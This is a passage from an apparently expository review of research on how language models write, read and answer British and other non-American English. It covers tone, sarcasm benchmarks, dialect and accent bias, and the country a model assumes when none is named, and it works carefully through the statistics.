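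One of the experiment's examples comes from a memoir whose author describes using the word "hope" as "almost like an apology in advance, a managing of expectations". The Llama base model continued with "A kind of fear, really, of putting too much on the line." OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote about "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" that is "brave, grounding, life-giving". GPT-4.5 might have made an American memoir just as effusive, so this example may not show a shift from a British voice to an American one. The experiment had no American texts for comparison, but the same method would work on them, since BE21 belongs to a family of matched collections that includes American ones.

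*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao, 2026) used a task that comes closer to measuring warmth and understatement than Biber's dimensions, none of which measures either. People read about someone who wants feedback on a creative work or performance. They learn how good it was, from zero to three hearts, and whether the person giving feedback wants to be informative, kind, or both. They then choose that person's reply by combining "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the rating is low, people often choose an understatement such as "wasn't terrible". GPT-4o's choices had a correlation of 0.75 with people's, while a small Llama model's had almost no correlation.

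In a second experiment, people and models wrote their own replies. The models relied on hedging and indirectness even in situations where people preferred to build rapport, for example with a compliment. Someone who thinks of hedging as British could therefore mistake a general tendency of models for a successful British imitation. Zhao did not separate British from American participants. Giving the multiple-choice task to both groups would be an easy way to test whether British people understate more than Americans.

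### Writing as a Londoner or a New Yorker

Few users give a model 500 words of British prose to imitate; they are more likely to use a persona prompt, which supplies little except the name of a group. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Writing Styles of Persona-Assigned LLMs*, Malik, Jiang and Chai (2024) compared writing produced with such prompts to writing by real people. They collected Reddit comments from forums for particular places and asked GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Llama 3, which newer models have since replaced, to comment on the same posts in the role of, for example, "a person from New York City".

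A program scored each comment on 768 attributes, such as "the author uses a negative tone", and the researchers grouped these into eight styles. They dropped the most common style, "Simple", and calculated the share of each of the other seven. Their places include four in America (New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Texas) and three in Britain (London, Manchester and Scotland). They did not compare the two countries, but we can do so by averaging their figures:

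| Writer | "Cheerful", American places | "Cheerful", British places | "Professional", American places | "Professional", British places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 15.3% | 17.0% | 13.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 | 20.1% | 16.1% | 14.2% | 7.6% |
| Mixtral | 26.8% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.7% | 38.3% | 21.9% | 12.5% |

The British Reddit comments were very slightly more cheerful than the American ones, contrary to the stereotype of gushing Americans and cool Britons. GPT-3.5 also made the British more cheerful, but by a much wider margin. Its Londoner was 44% cheerful, compared with 13% for real commenters in the London forum, and its New Yorker was 37% cheerful, compared with 23%. Only Llama 3 made the Americans clearly more cheerful. In the "Professional" style, the American places scored higher among the Reddit users, and all three models reproduced this gap.

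These averages are only suggestive. Places within a country differ more than the countries do. Among Reddit users, the cheerful share was 28% in Chicago and zero in Texas. The topics also differ, because each model answered posts from the forum it was imitating, and people in London and Los Angeles post about different things. New York's comments came from a forum for asking questions, which may explain their having the highest professional share of the seven. The style labels, which ChatGPT chose, are rough. One group of attributes puts making a judgmental statement and being scornful together with expressing an opinion "in a civil manner".

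Malik and colleagues summarize how far each model is from the Reddit users with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical:

divergence = sum over styles of P × log(P / Q)

Here *P* is a style's share among Reddit users and *Q* is its share in the model's comments. GPT-3.5's divergence was 1.78 for London and 0.41 for Manchester, but 1.58 of London's 1.78 comes from a single style, "Direct", which made up 8% of the real comments and none of the model's. The formula cannot divide by zero, so the researchers replaced the zero with a tiny number, which made the logarithm very large. Without that style, the divergence would be 0.20 for London and 0.32 for Manchester, so London's higher score is weak evidence that the model was worse at imitating Londoners. The same problem affects Texas, where Llama 3 scored 4.21. Its divergences were between 0.15 and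 0.23 for the other three American places and between 0.17 and 0.28 for the three British places, so there is little sign that it imitated Americans better.

A persona may also change a model's words without changing the view of people they express. Psychologists have found that people tend to describe behaviour in more abstract terms when it fits a stereotype, and more concretely when it does not. In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) looked for this pattern in six models by asking for short texts about, for example, a German who is always on time, a German who is not, and a German with an unrelated trait. The models wrote either as a plain assistant or as one of 11 personas, such as a socialist or a baby boomer.

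The personas' wording differed from the assistant's, but the level of abstraction was almost the same. On a scale of concreteness from 1 to 5, the largest Llama model scored 3.00 as an assistant describing people who fit the stereotype, 3.00 on average with the generational personas and 2.84 with the political ones. The models also described people who fit the stereotype and people who did not in almost equally abstract terms. None of the personas was national, so the study does not show whether a British persona would behave differently. If it behaved the same way, it might use British words such as "mate" and "queue" but describe people about as abstractly as the assistant does.

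Tint, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *ExpressivityBench*, found a similar weakness in how models convey identity. They told seven models to write texts that conveyed a property without naming it, such as a poem that conveys sadness or a blog post by an author under 20. Another model guessed the property from a list. The score is how much information the guess gives about the right answer, divided by the same figure for texts by people, so 1 means the model conveys the property as clearly as people do.

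All seven models scored between 2.2 and 3.3 for emotion. Every model scored below 1 for political slant, and most scored below 1 for the author's age and gender. To illustrate how the score would work for nationality, suppose that half the texts are British and half American, and that guesses of nationality are right 75% of the time for people's texts and 90% of the time for a model's, with equal accuracy for both countries. The guesses then provide 0.19 bits of information about nationality for people's texts and 0.53 bits for the model's, so the score is 2.8.

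The human texts in this benchmark are an imperfect baseline, because the models were trying to convey a property such as age, whereas a 19-year-old blogger was probably not trying to sound 19. This makes the models' high scores for emotion less surprising and their low scores for identity more surprising. Tint and colleagues did not test nationality, but their results suggest that a request for British writing could produce text that is strongly emotional but only faintly British. Other experiments have tested more directly which emotions models attribute to national personas.

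### A test for amplification

None of these studies compares the tone of matched American and British texts from both people and models. Malik and colleagues come closest, with unmatched topics and a rough measure. A proper test needs four sets of texts: by American people, by British people, by a model writing as an American and by the same model writing as a Briton. All four should respond to the same briefs, such as thanking a host, refusing a colleague's request or consoling a friend. Readers from both countries would then rate every text without knowing who or what wrote it. The two quantities to compare are

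human gap = average for American people − average for British people

model gap = average for the model's American texts − average for its British texts

and amplification is the model gap divided by the human gap. A value of 1 means that the model reproduces the human difference, a value above 1 means that it exaggerates it, and a value between 0 and 1 means that it flattens it. A negative value means that the model has the difference the wrong way round.

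The following ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, are invented:

| | American | British | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, people | 62 | 56 | 6 |
| Warmth, model | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| Formality, people | 50.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Formality, model | 54 | 51 | 3 |

The model widens the human gap in warmth by 9 points, from 6 to 15, and the gap in formality by only 2.5 points, from 0.5 to 3. Amplification is still higher for formality (3 / 0.5, or 6) than for warmth (15 / 6, or 2.5), because people in the two countries differ so little in formality that almost any difference in the model's texts is many times the human one.

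Chance makes this worse. Suppose that each of the four sets has 400 texts and that ratings within a set have a standard deviation of 20. If the texts are independent, the standard error of the human gap is 20 × √(2/400), or about 1.4, so the true gap in formality could plausibly be anywhere from −2.3 to 3.3. If it were 0.1, the amplification would be 30. If it were −0.5, it would be −6. When the human gap is this close to zero, researchers should subtract instead of dividing:

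excess gap = model gap − human gap

The standard error of this difference is 20 × √(4/400), or 2. The 9-point excess in warmth is more than four times that and would be hard to attribute to chance. The 2.5-point excess in formality could easily be due to chance. The warmth ratio of 2.5 is also imprecise. Even if we treat the model gap as exact, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 4.6 because of the uncertainty in the human gap.

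The Reddit figures show the same problem in real data. For the "Cheerful" style, the human gap is less than two points, so the ratios of roughly 5 for GPT-3.5 and −2 for Llama 3 don't mean much. For the "Professional" style, the human gap is 7.8 points and the ratios look sensible, at 0.9 for Llama 3 and 1.2 for GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. But these ratios depend on one badly matched source of text, New York, whose forum is for questions. Without it, the human gap falls to 4.7 points and the ratios rise to 1.4 for Llama 3, 1.6 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for Mixtral, so the models appear to exaggerate the gap rather than imitate it faithfully.

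Amplification also ignores errors that are the same for both countries. In the invented example, the model is warmer than people by 13 points when it writes as an American and by 4 when it writes as a Briton. A model that was 13 points too warm in both roles would have an amplification of 1 but would still sound wrong to readers in both countries. Researchers should therefore report the difference between model and human texts for each country, as well as the gap between the countries.

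A model may write in a different tone when told "Write in British English" than when told "You are a person from Manchester." The larger models in Nayeem and Rafiei's experiment still leaned American in many answers after a request for British English. If a model's American and British outputs differ little in tone, it may have learned similar tones for both, or it may not have fully switched to British English. Testing both instructions and scoring vocabulary separately from tone would help distinguish these explanations.

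Finally, researchers should calculate the American-British gaps separately for each kind of text before averaging them. In Murphy's website data, "please" was more common in British instructions than in American ones but less common in British arguments, and the two differences almost cancelled out in the total. If warmth varies in the same way, with Americans warmer in thank-you letters and the British warmer in condolence letters, the average human gap could be zero even though the countries differ in both.

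## How models read and answer British and other non-American English

A model has to read the tone of a British message correctly before it can answer in a suitable tone. Misreading also matters when the model writes no reply, for example when a company uses it to sort customer reviews into praise and complaints. *BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark (a standard set of test items with agreed answers) for sentiment and sarcasm in Australian, Indian and British English. It contains no American texts, so comparisons with American English have to come from other work.

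### The BESSTIE benchmark

The texts are Google reviews and Reddit comments. Srirag and colleagues took reviews of places in each country's cities, left out tourist attractions to avoid reviews by visitors, and kept only reviews with two or four stars. The comments came from forums such as "AustralianPolitics", "IndiaSpeaks" and "GreatBritishMemes". The researchers therefore labelled each text's variety by where it appeared rather than by how it was written. An Indian and a British annotator tried to identify the variety of 300 texts from the wording alone. Their agreement was only 0.26 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was highest for Indian English.

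One native speaker of each variety then labelled the texts as positive or negative and as sarcastic or not, discarding those with no clear attitude. Two of these three annotators also co-wrote the paper. A second native speaker relabelled 50 texts per variety as a check.

The researchers tested nine models. Six were older encoders, such as BERT, which classify text but aren't designed to write it, and three were text generators (Gemma 2, Mistral Small and Qwen2.5). They fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from the same variety before testing it. The score is the F-score, which combines precision and recall:

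F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated F separately for each of the two labels and took the plain average, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. The averages over all nine models were:

| Task | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Sentiment, Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Sarcasm, Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

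The reviews contained almost no sarcasm, so the sarcasm test used only the comments.

An F-score is not the percentage of answers a model gets right. Only 22% of the British comments were sarcastic, so a program that called every one of them sincere would be right 78% of the time but have an F-score of 0.44. *‘Are you joking, mate?’* (Joshi, 2025), an article for general readers by one of the benchmark's creators, treats the Australian F-score as a percentage when it describes models as detecting sarcasm "only 62% of the time".

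### Why sarcasm is harder than sentiment

On the same Reddit comments, the models averaged 0.75 for sentiment and 0.59 for sarcasm. A program can often get sentiment right from individual words, because people who liked something tend to use positive ones. In sarcasm, a positive word can express annoyance, as "love" does in Joshi's example, "I love being ignored".

Recognizing sarcasm can also require knowledge that isn't in the text. Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025), in *Nek Minit*, say Indian English speakers may not understand "The sun is out and I am at work yay" as sarcastic. A reader presumably has to know that the writer sees sunshine as a rare treat. People find sarcasm harder too, and in all three varieties the original and second annotators agreed less about it than about sentiment.

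### Whether a lower score shows bias

The sarcasm scores seem to show that models read Australian sarcasm best and Indian sarcasm worst, with British sarcasm in between. But the share of sarcastic comments also differed between the countries, and this affects the F-score. Imagine a program that catches 55% of sarcastic comments and wrongly flags 30% of sincere ones, whichever country they come from. It reads all three varieties equally well, yet its scores would differ:

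| | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comments labelled sarcastic | 42% | 22% | 13% |
| Score of the imaginary program | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Average score of the nine models | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Annotators' agreement on sarcasm (kappa) | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

The imaginary program almost exactly reproduces the real results, so the sarcasm scores are not evidence that models understand one country's sarcasm better than another's. The British test set is also small. Only about 63 of its 287 comments are sarcastic, so catching three more would raise the catch rate by almost five percentage points.

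One person per country did the labelling, and the forums covered different subjects, so the shares do not show that Australians are twice as sarcastic as the British.

Disagreement among annotators doesn't explain the British scores. If unreliable labels were lowering the scores, they should have affected Australian English most, because its annotators agreed least on both sentiment and sarcasm. These agreement figures are rough, though, because they come from only 50 double-labelled texts per variety.

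The low score for Indian reviews is harder to attribute to the makeup of the data. About three quarters of the reviews were positive in every country, so the share of each label can't account for it, and the models had more Indian reviews to learn from than Australian ones. Srirag and colleagues found 97 dialect features in 90 Indian texts that Mistral had misclassified, compared with 7 in 53 misclassified British texts. Dialect may therefore be the cause, but they didn't count the features in texts that Mistral classified correctly. If those texts contain just as many, dialect didn't cause the errors.

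At least 26 of the 53 British texts that Mistral got wrong, or about half, contained nothing distinctively British. The 53 texts had 7 dialect features, 15 local colloquial expressions and 5 cases where the reader needed more context, which together could affect at most 27 texts.

BESSTIE uses real texts, so it is more realistic than a test built from counterfactual pairs, but it provides weaker evidence of bias. When a model fails, the cause could be the variety of English or the difficulty of the text.

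### British and American reviews compared

A pilot study for the benchmark did include Americans. Srirag, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English*, added 29,512 reviews from New York City and used the reviewers' own star ratings as the right answers. This is a good test of understatement, because the stars record how pleased the customer was, however coolly the customer put it. Three small models had to separate good reviews from bad ones, with these average F-scores out of 100:

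| Reviews | American | British |
|---|---|---|
| One star against five | 93.5 | 96.9 |
| Two stars against four | 86.5 | 84.2 |
| Two stars against four, longest quarter only | 87.4 | 93.8 |

If British customers understate their opinions, the models should have trouble with the British two- and four-star reviews. They did slightly worse on these than on the American ones, but much better when the reviews were long. The British sample had fewer than half as many two-star reviews as the American one, which could explain the two-point gap. So the pilot gives little evidence that British reviews are harder for the models to read.

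The choice of reviews affects the scores much more than the country does. Joshi contrasts the benchmark's results with scores of about 97% on GLUE, a test that uses American English. However, Srirag and colleagues deliberately kept only two- and four-star reviews. One small model averaged 0.79 on those reviews across the benchmark's three countries and 0.96 on one- and five-star reviews, so the selection alone could produce a gap that large.

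Both studies also trained their models on the variety they were testing. A model trained on hundreds of British reviews with their ratings can learn what "not bad" means in Britain, but an off-the-shelf program may not have been trained on such examples. When the benchmark's researchers trained Mistral on one variety and tested it on another, its sentiment scores held up well, but its sarcasm scores fell. Some of that fall may have occurred because the forums covered different subjects.

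Understatement can also count against a writer whose meaning is clear. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, simulated interviews with 100 question-and-answer pairs and found that models gave hedged answers lower marks than equivalent answers without hedging. They report no result by nationality. Such models would put British candidates at a disadvantage if they hedge more than American candidates, but there is little evidence that they do.

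### Explaining Australian and Indian sarcasm

Singh and colleagues gave models the harder task of explaining why a text is sarcastic. They took 150 sarcastic texts from each of the Australian and Indian parts of the benchmark and 150 from FLUTE, an American dataset of figurative language. The model could explain the sarcasm, say that the text wasn't sarcastic, or say that it needed more context. Since every text was sarcastic, only an explanation counted as correct detection. GPT-4o then graded the explanations from 0 to 5.

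These are the results for Gemma 3, the better of the two models. The grades are for the plain question.

| | American | Australian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm detected, plain question | 97% | 70% | 59% |
| Same, after naming the country | not tested | 72% | 61% |
| Same, with a web search tool | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| Same, with five reasoning steps | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Average grade of explanations | 4.70 | 2.92 | 2.62 |

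Gemma failed in different ways on the two non-American sets. In 36 of its 45 Australian errors on the plain question, it took the text to be sincere. In 43 of its 61 Indian errors, it asked for more context, and web search reduced these requests to 4. Naming the country hardly helped on either set, so not knowing where the texts came from doesn't fully explain Gemma's difficulty.

The five-step method asks the model to identify the situation, separate real beliefs from pretended ones, form a first explanation, check it and then revise it. The method worked well on this test, but the test included no sincere texts, so a model that called every text sarcastic would score 100%. We therefore can't tell whether the extra steps made Gemma better at recognizing sarcasm or just more likely to call any text sarcastic.

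Differences between the datasets also explain part of the gap between countries. FLUTE is meant to illustrate figurative language, whereas the other texts include comments taken out of Reddit conversations. A fair comparison would use comments from American city forums, and it should also include British comments, which Singh and colleagues left out.

### ChatGPT's replies to ten varieties of English

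The fullest evidence on how models answer is still a 2024 experiment by Fleisig and colleagues, although the models it tested are now obsolete. They collected about 50 everyday messages in each of ten varieties of English: standard American, standard British, African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean. GPT-3.5 Turbo replied to each message. Two researchers then counted ten distinctive features of each variety in the messages and replies.

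The replies had 78% as many American features as the American messages and 72% as many British features as the British messages. The equivalent figure was 16% for Indian English, 13% for Nigerian, 10% for Kenyan and between 2% and 4% for the other five varieties.

The British figure overstates how British the replies were, because GPT-3.5 seems to have kept British features mainly where American English shares them. The model kept nine of the ten British features in at least some replies, but eight of those nine are grammatical patterns also found in American English, such as the "-s" in "that helps". Only distinctive vocabulary, such as "flat" for an apartment, set the British replies apart from American ones, and British spelling almost disappeared.

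Native speakers rated replies to the eight other varieties worse on average than replies to the two standard ones for comprehension, condescension, stereotyping (19% worse) and demeaning content (25% worse). Raters found the replies to all eight, including Irish and Scottish English, more condescending, especially those to Jamaican and Singaporean English. Replies to all of the eight except African American English were also more stereotyped. Warmth and friendliness were similar for most varieties, so a reply can be both friendly and condescending.

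Some of these differences may come from the materials, since the American and British messages were Reddit posts, the Indian and Nigerian ones were letters, and the Singaporean ones were text messages. Each group of speakers also rated only replies to its own variety, and groups may use a five-point scale differently. The large gap in surviving features is less open to this objection because the same research team counted the features for all ten varieties.

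Telling GPT-3.5 to match the user's style, an obvious remedy, raised stereotyping by 9% and lowered comprehension by 6%. Given the same instruction, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on comprehension (by 10%) and warmth (by 6%), but its replies were 18% more stereotyped. The increase in stereotyping was 39% for the two standard varieties and 14% for the others. A British user who wanted a more British reply might therefore have received a caricature. The GPT-4 results are tentative because they rest on only about 22 rated replies per variety.

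### Knowledge questions in other varieties

Real messages differ in content as well as in dialect, so several newer studies reword the same questions instead. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used a program that applies grammatical rules to turn questions from standard American English into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian, Singaporean and Southern US English. For example, "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying" in African American English. The answer options stayed the same. The questions came from three collections, including BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google) and MMLU (questions on 57 subjects).

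The paper's summary gives a loss of accuracy of up to 20%. This figure counts only questions that a model had answered correctly in American English, and that choice inflates the loss. For Singaporean English, which usually had the largest losses, the results were:

| Model and questions | All questions, American wording | All questions, Singaporean wording | Singaporean wording, only questions answered correctly in American |
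|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, BoolQ | 87.7% | 84.6% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU | 71.5% | 68.7% | 88.8% |
| Gemma 2B, MMLU | 34.1% | 34.1% | 78.4% |

Gemma lost more than a fifth of the MMLU answers it had got right, but its overall accuracy didn't change, so it must have gained about as many on questions it had previously got wrong. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that scores 34% is guessing much of the time, and any rewording will change some of its correct guesses to wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini's overall loss of about three points is a better estimate of the harm. That estimate may still be too low for real users, since Pan and colleagues cite research that found larger losses on African American English written by people than on rule-generated versions.

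Three grammatical rules caused much of the drop in performance: using "it" for "there" (as in "it's some milk in the fridge"), leaving out "is" before a noun ("she a doctor"), and using "y'all". On questions where one of these rules applied, it alone accounted for at least 45% of the drop. Standard British English has none of them. The study didn't test British English, but it gives little reason to expect that "colour" or "at the weekend" would make a model worse at answering chemistry questions.

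Other benchmarks show the same pattern for non-standard English, though their main results also need careful interpretation. *Trans-EnV* converted six sets of questions into 38 varieties and found that accuracy fell by up to 46.3% across seven models, but the largest drop among so many combinations is a poor guide to the typical one. Gupta (2025), in *EnDive*, removed translations that were nearly identical to the originals and found that models consistently did worse on dialect than on standard American English. This filtering makes the test harder than one in which many sentences barely change.

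### Prestige and stigma

Standard British English is the language of the BBC and of many governments and schools, and people rarely assume that someone who uses it is uneducated. Speakers of African American English or Nigerian Pidgin often face that assumption. A test that compares only standard American English with African American English can't show whether a model is reacting to a variety's low prestige or to its speakers' race.

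Abdullah and Orji, two researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada, tested how ten models judge writers who use different varieties of English. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning in standard American English, African American English, standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. The models judged the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and the researchers measured how strongly each model relied on words such as "reliable" or "shady". The models associated different varieties with different stereotypes. Including two Nigerian varieties helps separate the effect of nationality from that of prestige, since both suggest a Nigerian writer but only one has high prestige. A British version could compare standard English with a working-class variety from the same city.

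### Spoken accents

Many models now accept speech, which gives them another clue to where a user comes from. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports a University of Washington study of how models score speakers in interviews and tests. Models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script, so the models must have responded to something in the voices or recordings. An examiner might reasonably consider clarity in a pronunciation test, but a lower score for the same answer in a job interview is hard to defend. British speakers were among those favoured, as they were in the ChatGPT experiment.

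A model's replies to speech can be equally polite across accents but differ in quality. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared replies to six English accents, using another model as the judge. The judge rated the replies equally respectful in 88% of comparisons, but helpfulness varied more. LFM2-Audio was most helpful to speakers with a Southern British accent and least helpful to those with an Eastern European one, a gap of 0.59 points. For Qwen3-Omni, the largest gap between accents was only 0.14. When the judge chose the best and worst replies in a group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American. The effect is therefore small, though the many ties on respect could partly mean that the judge misses subtle differences in tone.

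A speaker's accent may hardly affect how accurately a model answers factual questions. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) reports that one model's accuracy was 79.5% to 80.5% for American voices, 79.5% to 80.0% for British ones and 78.75% to 79.25% for Indian ones. Reversing the order of the answer options changed its accuracy by up to 5.25 percentage points. Accent has less room to affect a multiple-choice answer than a judgement of how good a speaker is.

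*VoiceBBQ* (2025) tested two speech models for social bias and found almost no change between accents in Qwen2-Audio but visible changes in LLaMA-Omni. The paper attributes the difference to the component that converts sound in each model, which filters out much of the variation between speakers in Qwen2-Audio but keeps it in LLaMA-Omni.

*Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) notes that in several collections of recorded speech, speech-to-text programs have consistently lower error rates on American English than on British varieties, by several percentage points. If a voice assistant passes the transcript to a language model, transcription errors may cause the model to misread a British user's tone.

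An average for "British" speech also hides differences in how systems treat accents within Britain. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026), a pilot study, tested specialized classifiers, rather than chatbots, that look for signs of cognitive decline in the speech of people in the UK. The classifiers more often overestimated the severity of decline in speakers with a South Yorkshire accent.

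## The country a model assumes when none is named

Many questions have answers that depend on the country but don't say which country the user means. "What is the legal drinking age?", for example, contains no place name or local spelling that would identify one. The model can ask which country the user means, list the answers for several, or assume one. A model that assumes an American user may also adopt an American tone, but the two main studies of these assumptions, both from 2026, looked only at which countries' examples and facts appeared in the answers. One found a strong leaning towards Japan, and the other found a strong leaning towards the United States.

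### Cultural questions and Japan

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tests eight models in 24 languages on CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions), a set of 1,320 questions on 66 cultural topics, from mythology to labour. GPT-5.1 drafted the questions, and the researchers removed accidental references to places. The models tested included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which newer models have since replaced.

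One question in the CROQ format is "What sacred texts are studied (in region/place)?" The model chooses the place. A second model then lists up to five countries the reply refers to. A reply about Buddhist texts in Japan adds one to Japan's count, whether or not its claims are true. The researchers checked 264 of these lists by hand, in four languages, and about 98% were correct.

Most replies referred to a country where the language of the question is official, with the share ranging from 43% to 78% depending on the model. It also varied by language, from 31% in English to 83% in Assamese, which is spoken mainly in north-eastern India. Guessing the country from the language is often sensible, since a person who writes in Assamese probably has a connection to India, but a person who writes in English could be almost anywhere.

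Fernandez de Landa and colleagues then excluded countries where the language is official. Among the rest, Japan came first in five models and the United States in two, and they tied in the eighth. Japan also led in most subject areas, seven of 11 according to a Taiwanese news report, *AI也沉迷動漫？* (吳, 2026) ("Is AI hooked on anime too?"), which lists the United States, India, China and France next.

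For seven of the languages, the table shows the share of replies that mention each country, calculated from the published counts. Each language has 10,560 replies.

| Language | Countries where it is official | Japan | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31% | 27.4% | 19.2% | 3.1% |
| Chinese | 48% | 19.5% | 13.8% | 3.0% |
| Russian | 36% | 13.5% | 6.2% | 1.1% |
| French | 56% | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.8% |
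| Korean | 59% | 10.1% | 12.4% | 2.2% |
| Swahili | 78% | 2.2% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Assamese | 83% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Excluding each language's "own" countries exaggerates Japan's lead, because it removes every American mention in English, the language in which models mention the widest range of countries, but keeps the Japanese mentions in English. With this exclusion, Japan has 39% more mentions than the United States. In the 22 languages that are official in neither country, the lead shrinks to 18%, and each country leads in 11 languages. Still, the models mentioned Japan more often than the United States even in English, where American examples would be the obvious choice.

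### Local facts and the United States

The second study is about facts that differ from place to place. For *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) wrote 44 questions, such as "What is the national emergency phone number?" and "What is the common format for dates?" Translators put them into 12 languages without adding any hint of a country, so each of the 32 models answered 528 questions. The reported size of the test, LocQA, is 2,156 questions because it counts each question once for each of 49 places with its own correct answer.

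For the 11 languages other than English, they measured how far a model leans towards American answers:

American pull = share of replies that include the American answer − share expected by chance

The second term is needed because an American answer can also be correct locally. The researchers calculate it by finding, for each question, the proportion of the language's countries where the American answer is also correct.

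In one of the paper's examples, a model asked in Korean for "my international telephone country code" replied that it depends on the location and listed +82 for Korea, +1 for the United States and Canada, and +81 for Japan. The reply includes the American answer, which is wrong for both North and South Korea, so this question scores 1 − 0 = 1. In another example, a model asked in Indonesian for the legal drinking age answered 21, which is the age in both the United States and Indonesia. LocQA has two countries for that language, Indonesia and Malaysia, so the expected share is at least a half and the question scores at most 0.5. A model's final score is averaged over the questions in each language, then over the 11 languages.

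On average, 50% of replies included the American answer, compared with the 26% expected by chance, so the average pull was 0.24. The pull ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. A model that avoids concrete answers also scores low, so a low score doesn't always reflect greater knowledge of the world. The judging model classified 18% of replies as containing neither a correct local answer nor the American one.

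The pull toward American answers also includes both harmless and harmful replies. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one, as in the Korean example, where the user loses only a little time. In another 8.7%, it gave an American answer that was also right in some countries where the language is spoken, such as "911" in Spanish, which works in Mexico but not in Spain. Only 6.5% of replies replaced the local answer entirely. For example, a model asked in French when "the constitution" was signed gave the date of the American one.

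Naming the country removes the ambiguity, but models still sometimes give American answers. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated the test with instructions such as "Locale: Mexico" and found that, among the stronger models, the more accurate ones made fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of those mistakes were American answers.

### British and American answers in English

The American pull does not cover questions in English. For those, Mor-Lan and colleagues used a different score, which compares seven English-speaking countries with each other:

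score for a country = its share of the matches in the model's replies / its expected share

A score above 1 means that a country's answers appear more often than expected. The paper lists the United States as over-represented, and South Africa, New Zealand and Australia as under-represented. It puts the United Kingdom in neither group, which suggests that the United Kingdom fell in between, but it does not compare British and American answers directly.

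The expected-share calculation can make the United States look favoured when a model gives a complete answer. Suppose, to simplify slightly, that the drinking age is 21 in the United States and 18 in the other six countries, and that a model gives both ages and says where each applies. Each country gets one match, so the American share is 1/7, or 14%. The expected share weights each country by the number of countries that share its answer. The United States has a weight of 1 and each of the others has a weight of 6, so the American expected share is 1/37, or about 3%. On this question alone, a complete and correct reply would give the United States a score of 5.3 and the United Kingdom 0.88. The real scores pool all 44 questions, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

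Across the languages in LocQA, a country's score rose by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in its number of speakers. The United States has five times Britain's population, so this trend would put its score roughly 0.13 higher. The true gap could be quite different, because population explains only 41% of the variation between countries.

Google Research's public dataset *LocQA* lists British and American answers separately, so a researcher could use it to measure more directly which country a model assumes. They could drop the questions where the two answers agree, such as the first workday of the week, and count how many of the remaining replies give only the American answer, only the British one, or both. Replies that give both would not count as leaning towards either country.

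On the cultural questions in English, the eight models mentioned the United States 2,028 times and the United Kingdom 323 times, a ratio of about 6 to 1. That is only a little higher than the ratio of their populations, so British culture is not strikingly neglected by that standard. But the models mentioned Japan nine times as often as the United Kingdom, though Japan has less than twice the population.

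### Why the two studies name different countries

The two tests require different kinds of guess. A question about sacred texts calls for a good example, and a country with famous and distinctive traditions is a natural choice wherever the user lives. A question about the emergency number requires the model to guess where the user is, and Japan would be a strange guess for someone writing in Portuguese. A model could therefore favour Japan in the first test and America in the second without inconsistency.

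The scoring also contributes to the disagreement. Mor-Lan and colleagues counted American answers in every language but Japanese answers only when the question was in Japanese, so their test could not have found a general leaning towards Japan. For example, the Korean reply about telephone codes gave both Japan's code and America's, but only the American one affected the score.

The bias towards American answers in LocQA also varies by subject. For questions about the state and the country, which make up about half of the test, the American answer appeared in 41% of replies, against 10% expected by chance. For leisure and culture, the figures were 38% and 31%, and for law they were 59% and 54%. The small gap for leisure and culture fits the idea that models look beyond America for cultural examples, but it is weak evidence because the category has only three questions, and two of them are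 about the retirement age and the average number of children per family.

### Base models and tuned models

Both studies also compared base models with their post-trained, or tuned, versions. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested eight such pairs in English, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, and report average counts out of 1,320 questions. The last two columns give those counts as a share of the replies that named a usable country, because the base models failed to name one 243 times on average and the tuned models only 13 times.

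| Country mentioned | Base, count | Tuned, count | Base, share of usable replies | Tuned, share of usable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 148 | 341 | 14% | 26% |
| United States | 299 | 343 | 28% | 26% |
| India | 146 | 92 | 14% | 7% |
| United Kingdom | 41 | 39 | 4% | 3% |

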